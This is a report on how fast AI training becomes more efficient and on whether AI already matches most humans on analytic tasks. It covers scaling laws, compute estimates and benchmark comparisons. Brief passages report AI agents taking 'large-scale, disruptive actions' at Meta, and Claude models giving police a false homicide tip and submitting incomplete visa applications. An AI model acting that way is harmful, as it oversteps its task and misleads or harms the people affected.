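# Algorithmic efficiency gains and when AI may match most humans on analytic tasks

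## What does it mean to train AI more efficiently?

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) describes how much computing a developer needs to bring a model to a given level of ability. Developers keep lowering that amount through better designs, training methods and data, so a result that once required one of the world's largest computers can later be achieved on a much smaller one. This raises the question of whether such gains, applied to existing data and hardware, could produce systems that match or exceed most people on analytic tasks, and if so, when. In this report's working definition, which is not a standard one, an analytic task is one that a person does by reasoning over information, without physical action, and whose result someone else can judge, such as a proof, a legal memo or a computer program. AI systems already meet some versions of the "most humans" threshold,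 so a predicted date is hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

### Training compute

Most of the evidence concerns large language models. A large language model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), have the model predict each next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs per second.

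Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way of counting. To make a prediction, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token: it multiplies by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, then, training compute C comes to

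C ≈ 6 × N × D

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both numbers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token, because the network routes each token through a few of its many blocks. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Only active parameters are used in the arithmetic, so training took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the total more than thirtyfold. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of peak would need four weeks. At the small end of the range, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset.

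*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the rule of six with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. The rule omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Where developers keep N and D secret, analysts multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training and the share of the peak that the chips actually reached. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference of that size hardly matters when one model used a thousand times the compute of another, but it matters a good deal when the efficiency gain in dispute is a factor of two.

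The 33 trillion tokens were used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a set criterion. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure excludes all of this post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on examples added only about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but that post-training made up roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. Most developers do not publish how their compute is divided between pretraining and post-training.

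### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers track pretraining with the loss, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.76 corresponds to guessing among about 16 equally likely tokens. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. This one is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and researchers can extend such curves to predict the results of runs that nobody has done yet. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on an unusual type of network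 whose units fire in discrete pulses. A curve fitted to small runs predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times the compute of the largest of them, and the measured loss was 2.76.

The most influential later version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited data. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, and the split is best when αA/Nᵅ equals βB/Dᵝ. In practice α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and shows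 that if both exponents are about 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the best ratio is the familiar 20 tokens per parameter.

This contradicted the earlier advice. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage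 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gain came from dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and data. A scaling law therefore applies to a particular way of training, and a better way gets better results from the same compute.

Loss is only an indirect measure of ability. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average scores across many tasks to some extent, but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Analysts who want a more direct measure of ability use benchmark scores or a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

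### Efficiency as a shift of the curve

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a leftward shift of the curve on a graph with ability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal. This shift means developers can reach the same ability with less compute, through better algorithms or better data.

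The compute-equivalent gain measures how much more efficient a new training method is than an old one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) explain how to calculate it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using compute C for each, and record how well both perform. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C.

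Suppose the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁴. The efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴, measured in old-method FLOP. The developer can reach the same score with a third of the compute, or use the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, now worth 9 × 10²⁴, to train a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects: an access effect, where more developers can reach the old level of performance, and a performance effect, where the richest developers reach a higher one. How much higher depends on how quickly loss falls as effective compute grows. Under the 2020 scaling law, tripling effective compute lowers loss by only about 5%.

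The size of a gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues applied their method to InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 times for following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many more, so the 3,900 is not a general multiplier. Using a single figure also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. Some methods help more at larger scale, so a gain measured in small experiments may not hold for the largest runs.

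Researchers give the rate of efficiency gains either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability to fall by half. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). A halving time of 8 months is therefore a yearly factor of about 2.8, and a yearly factor of 3 is a halving time of about 7.6 months. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured.

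| Yearly factor | Halving time | FLOP needed after three years to match a model that took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8 | 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10²² |

Whether training efficiency improves 2.8-fold or 3-fold a year makes little difference over three years. The difference between 3-fold and 10-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 37 over the same period, and much of the disagreement over when AI may match most humans on analytic tasks starts from gaps of that kind.

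### Gains of other kinds

Cheaper hardware also lowers the cost of training, and people often confuse it with algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues distinguish how many FLOP a dollar buys, which depends on hardware, from how much ability each FLOP yields, which depends on algorithms. The effects multiply, so if chips deliver twice the FLOP per dollar and a new method needs a third as many FLOP for the same ability, the cost falls to a sixth. Without the better chips, it would fall only to a third.

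The cost of running a finished model is separate from the cost of training it. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. This saves compute whenever the model is used, but does not by itself make a model cheaper to train. Developers sometimes trade one kind of efficiency for the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which wastes training compute but produces a model that is cheap to run. They can also use more compute to run a model instead of training it further. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a second model picked the best of 100 candidate answers to mathematics problems. This improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have, but made each answer about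 200 times as expensive.

Efficiency gains can reduce the computation needed both to train a model and to use it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's pretrained version performs about as well as V4-Pro's while activating at most 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better selection of training data. Each token takes a third of the arithmetic or less, in training and in use, though the total computation for training also depends on the number of tokens.

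This measure works poorly for new abilities. In an early study of efficiency in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI pointed out that efficiency gains can be measured only on tasks an earlier model could already do. When a method first makes an ability possible, the compute required may fall from an infeasible amount to a merely large one, and no finite ratio captures that. They thought these first advances made up a larger share of conceptual progress than the efficiency gains that followed. They also treated sample efficiency, learning from less data, as a separate measure, and it is the one that matters where data is scarce.

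Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger or larger one, is the hardest case for the definition. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The gain is roughly thirtyfold if only the student's compute is counted. Including the teacher's brings the total to 103% of the original, so there is no gain, at least until the same teacher has trained several students. Researchers usually leave the teacher out, but EU regulators count the original model's compute toward a distilled model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Erben and colleagues had suggested counting the compute that a fixed teacher uses during the student's training but not the compute used to train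 the teacher. Epoch AI raises a problem that is more serious for forecasting. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but if nobody has trained a model beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives no access to abilities that require more training compute than that.

### Four questions inside the main one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a system to match most humans on analytic tasks would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and that existing hardware can supply 10²⁷ FLOP for one training run. Efficiency then has to improve tenfold, which takes about two years if efficiency triples each year. Every number in this forecast is open to dispute.

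The 10²⁸ figure depends on what counts as matching most humans. Beating the median adult on short written questions is much easier than completing a professional's week-long project to a professional standard, and knowing how much compute one requires is little help in estimating how much the other requires.

The two-year figure depends on how much more efficient training can become. The past rate of improvement will continue only if there are more improvements to find and researchers, or AI systems working for them, keep finding them as quickly.

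Data may set a limit that more compute cannot overcome. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, if the amount of training data, D, stays fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/Dᵝ, however large the model grows. Whether the existing data is enough depends on how low that minimum is and whether better data or better ways of learning can lower it.

The 10²⁷ figure depends on how many of the world's chips one developer can gather for a single training run, and for how long. Developers also need chips to answer users' requests and to run the experiments in which researchers look for further efficiency gains.

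## Do AI systems already match most humans on analytic tasks?

The best AI systems already do better than most adults on short questions with checkable answers, and in some fields they do better than most of the professionals researchers have tested. But they still fail most of the time on long, loosely specified work. A claim that AI "matches most humans" can refer to any of four standards.

| Bar | What a system has to do | Where it stood in late 2026 |
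|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Beat the middle person in a sample of the public | Passed on short tasks |
| Median professional | Beat a typical practitioner in that person's own field | Passed on some written tests, contested for real practice |
| Top expert | Equal or beat the best people in the field | Passed in parts of mathematics, contested in forecasting |
| Whole job | Finish paid work to a professional standard with no help | Not passed |

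Whether AI matches most people depends as much on the kind of task as on which people it is compared with. Most published comparisons use short questions because these are cheaper to run and easier to score. A short question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a grader can check the answer. Work for a client may involve dozens of files, a goal that is only partly stated, and no single right result.

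### The median adult

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of learning, has run one of the largest comparisons between AI and ordinary people. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%, while the foundation put the human score at 100%.

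According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, that 100% means that every game was solved by at least two people from a panel of around ten, not that a typical person solved them all. The 458 participants were members of the public who came to a test center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. On the 25 games with public data, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

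A LessWrong commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking" because the scoring rule guarantees people a high score however the average person performs. That criticism of the headline number is fair. The rule also makes the test harder for AI than a comparison with the median adult would, because the foundation bases each level's score on the median number of actions among people who completed it and ignores everyone who got stuck. To score 100%, a system must complete every level in about as few actions as the typical successful player.

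OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These scores are not directly comparable to the 42%, because they depend on speed as well as completion and come from different games. Still, someone who finishes fewer than half the games cannot score near 99.9%.

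The previous version of the test had a similar history. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the test's technical paper that the average person solved at most 53% of the tasks, and reports that GPT-5.2 and a refined version of Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher.

The median member of the public also does worse than some language models at forecasting, a very different kind of task. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores predictions about future events. By October 2025 the median member of the public ranked 22nd on its leaderboard, behind several language models, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

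AI systems appear to have passed the median-adult bar for short tasks, though the human sample was paid volunteers in San Francisco, who don't represent people in general. ARC Prize does not call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the games it uses have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life.

### The median professional

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* comparing doctors with an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system places an "orchestrator" around a language model. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the orchestrator simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

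An early version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and releases only the information that the doctor or AI system requests. The doctor or system must also decide when to stop and give a diagnosis. This is closer to a consultation than to a multiple-choice exam, where the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts.

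EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. These results don't reflect ordinary clinical practice, because the cases are unusual by design and the physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The study's second set, which contains more typical emergency cases, is a better guide to the median professional. MAI-DxO scored 80% on that set and physicians scored 47%.

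A separate study in *Science* found a smaller lead for AI. An OpenAI model that received emergency patients' records and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Neither result shows that patients would do better. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft's simulation did not measure treatment or outcomes. Microsoft plans a trial with a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently, but has given no start date.

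Part of MAI-DxO's success comes from the software around the model. In the 2025 version, the orchestrator raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points without further training. A forecast based only on training compute would miss this kind of gain.

Outside medicine, the broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

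People with 14 years' experience are probably better than the median in their field, which makes the result stronger. But *GDPval* supplies the full instructions and files at the start and asks for one finished product. Professionals spend much of their day finding out what the client wants and noticing that something is missing, and none of that affects the score. AI systems probably already outperform the median professional in many occupations on well-specified written work, but nobody has tested them on the whole of a professional's job.

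### The top expert

Forecasting is useful for comparing AI with the most skilled people because nobody knows the answers when the test begins, so a model cannot have memorized them from its training data.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters with strong track records. According to Metaculus, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions in the spring 2026 round. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organizers combined each side's predictions into a team forecast, mostly by taking the median, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, with zero meaning a tie.

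| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, but this doesn't prove that the teams were equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Individual rankings still favor people. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so the team comparisons above don't reflect the level of AI forecasters in general.

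In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had already reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places on August 20. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

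How AI ranks against humans in an open contest depends heavily on which people are counted. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd against 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* also places it 33rd against the 54 people who forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects to part of the evidence. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 human and AI entries tested by August 11, none reliably beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. If repeating the price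 does about as well as the best entry, a near tie on those questions may show only that both sides stayed close to the market. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, which use different questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are closer to what a government or company wants to know before making a decision.

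The evidence is plainer in mathematics. Models can now solve important open problems, as de Neufville points out, and by definition no expert had solved these before. AI has therefore surpassed the top experts on particular mathematical problems. This does not necessarily mean it can do the same in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### A whole job, done unaided

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to testing whole jobs. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

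A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very fast, but at 41.3% the best system still fails on most projects. The index compares the system only with the one person who did each job, so the score doesn't mean that it is better than 41% of freelancers. The human score is 100% by construction, much as in ARC-AGI-3. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fall short on some projects too, so a fair human score would be below 100%. But a freelancer who failed on three projects out of five would soon lose their clients, so it is hard to believe that the fair score is as low as 41%.

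A job also involves tasks that aren't part of any single project, such as choosing what to work on and dealing with the consequences of earlier mistakes. The evidence on these comes mostly from employers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, covers Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60% and hand work to AI agents. It reports that some of the agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". Another report describes how AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. In October, AI Forecast Ledger noted a study of programmers, which found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all.

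All of these cases reflect factors besides ability. Companies also review human programmers' code, and a hospital may keep its radiologists for legal reasons even if a model reads scans better. But AI agents have not passed the bar of doing whole jobs unaided. If they could, some employer would by now have a strong financial reason to show it, and the Remote Labor Index also suggests that they can't.

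### Why ability is so uneven

An AI system can solve an open problem in mathematics and then botch a freelance project, partly because small error rates compound over many steps. If a task has n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, then the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the hundred-step task succeeds 90% of the time.

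The same formula shows how success rates on long tasks can rise suddenly. If, for illustration, every project in the Remote Labor Index had 100 steps, a success rate of 2.5% would correspond to an error rate of about 3.6% per step, and 41.3% to about 0.9%. A fourfold drop in the error rate would therefore have raised the success rate sixteenfold. Real steps are not independent. A worker who catches mistakes can do much better than the formula implies, and one whose early misunderstanding spoils all the later steps can do worse. Still, success depends on length strongly enough that some forecasters measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate.

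Performance also depends on memory. ARC Prize tested Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games in two setups. At its lowest reasoning effort above none, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% when the system preserved its reasoning between moves. A person playing a game remembers the plan from one turn to the next. Some failures on long tasks may therefore occur because the surrounding software doesn't keep the model's reasoning, and developers can fix that without training a better model.

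Training probably contributes too. Reinforcement learning works well on proofs and computer programs because another program can check them, but a program can't check the response to a vague assignment in the same way. Models are likely to be strongest where developers can most easily generate practice problems that can be graded reliably.

People's abilities are also uneven, but they tend to go together. An employer can learn a lot from an exam result because someone who passes a hard exam can usually also fill in a form correctly and judge when not to send it. That inference is much weaker with AI. AI Forecast Ledger reports that Anthropic found its Claude models had, during evaluations and internal use, given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Hardly anyone capable of doctoral-level work would need to be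 warned against doing either.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

There is also a philosophical dispute about whether AI has human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* that February, argues that it does. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

The argument extracted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) starts by assuming that humans have general intelligence. Some people deny that anyone does, but the argument sets that view aside as too far from the usual debate about AI. It also assumes that general intelligence comes in degrees and does not require superhuman ability. On this account, many features of human thought are not essential to general intelligence, so a machine could have it without resembling a person.

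The third premise concerns evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the authors' proposal to judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. The first tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes results such as an olympiad gold medal, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. Above that is a superhuman tier of revolutionary discoveries, which the authors do not require because few humans make them.

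Finally, they argue that current models meet the first two tiers. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of their evidence, including a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also answer critics who name a harder task after every success. In their view, a theory that always predicts failure just beyond the latest achievement is dogma. They conclude that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

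*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, accuses them of slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", which has become a technical and commercial term with its own associations. Its larger complaint is that the question itself is a poor one. That seems right, at least for forecasting, because someone can accept every premise and still not know whether a model could take over an accountant's job next year.

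The premise about evidence is also less secure than it looks. We accept exams and conversation as evidence of general intelligence in people partly because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, which is much less true of AI systems. Chen and colleagues can reply that intelligence admits degrees and that no person is good at everything. The disagreement is then about how uneven a general intelligence's abilities can be, which more olympiad medals will not resolve.

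*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted areas from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

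Those scores are more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed GPT-5, so the pattern across areas is more informative than the total. A model can be far above the average adult in one area and score zero in another. The equal weights are also a choice and do not follow from the psychology. They allow a system to reach 90% with no lasting memory, although a new employee who remembered nothing from one day to the next could not do most jobs.

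## How fast has training become more efficient?

Developers have probably been cutting the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability several-fold a year, but nobody knows the rate well. Central estimates for language models run from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of the rest arises because some researchers measure how little compute a new model needs to match an old record, while others try to measure how much algorithmic improvements help the largest models set new records. Nearly all of them use loss or benchmark scores, so their estimates apply more to definitions of matching "most humans" that are based on short tasks than to whole jobs.

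### A line through the cheapest models

The simplest method uses each model's release date, score and training compute. The researcher picks a score and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. These models should fall along a straight line when their compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and the slope gives the yearly rate of efficiency gain.

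Hernandez and Brown used a version of this method in 2020. They retrained popular open-source image classifiers and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The compute needed had halved every 15 or 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Because they did the training themselves, they knew how much compute each model had used, while most later researchers have had to rely on estimates.

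In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks, then drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

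The two figures differ mainly because of the line for an index score of 45, where the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. On most of the other lines, it fell between 9-fold and 70-fold a year. Leaving out the 45 line brings the weighted average down to about 25-fold. That line covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week.

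A commenter on LessWrong, where Scher posted the analysis, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold, a small gap for this subject.

Missing data probably also makes the lines for the lowest levels start too high and fall too steeply. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the dataset to pass the levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Models trained with less compute had almost certainly passed some of these levels earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it.

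Comparing two models directly avoids some of these problems. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which its developer released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training became about 40 times more efficient per year. The two models had similar scores before post-training, so the gain did not come only from teaching the newer model to reason. But the newer model is more expensive to use because it writes much longer answers.

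A comparison over a longer period gives a slower rate. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, though the two used about the same training compute. Epoch AI converts that difference into compute based on how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute across OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimates that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year. Over five years, that compounds to a gain of about 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

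### A scaling law with a time term

The other method uses all the models in a dataset, including those that set no records. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each of its two error terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the unpredictability of the text. A and B set the size of the two error terms, and α and β set how quickly more parameters and more data reduce them. Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The new constants, a and b, are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two errors when N and D stay the same.

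A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(a/α) and the amount of data by e^(b/β). The effective number of parameters doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. As an invented example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

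Ho and colleagues gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses measured on text from Wikipedia and a standard newspaper corpus. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose sets E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cited this range, rounded to 2 to 6.

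The interval assumes that the chosen formula is correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the central estimate barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or gains of 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year. They calculated that at the central rate, progress from 2014 to 2023 would have been equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute, but they found no gain even half that large in their data.

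*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way. They subtract the growth that capital and labor can explain from total growth, and call the remainder productivity. Efficiency in training is the part of AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in estimating the effect of compute also makes the efficiency estimate wrong.

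Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran into this problem when they moved from loss to general ability. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. They then assumed that

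C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the ability gained from more compute, and b (unrelated to the b above) is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

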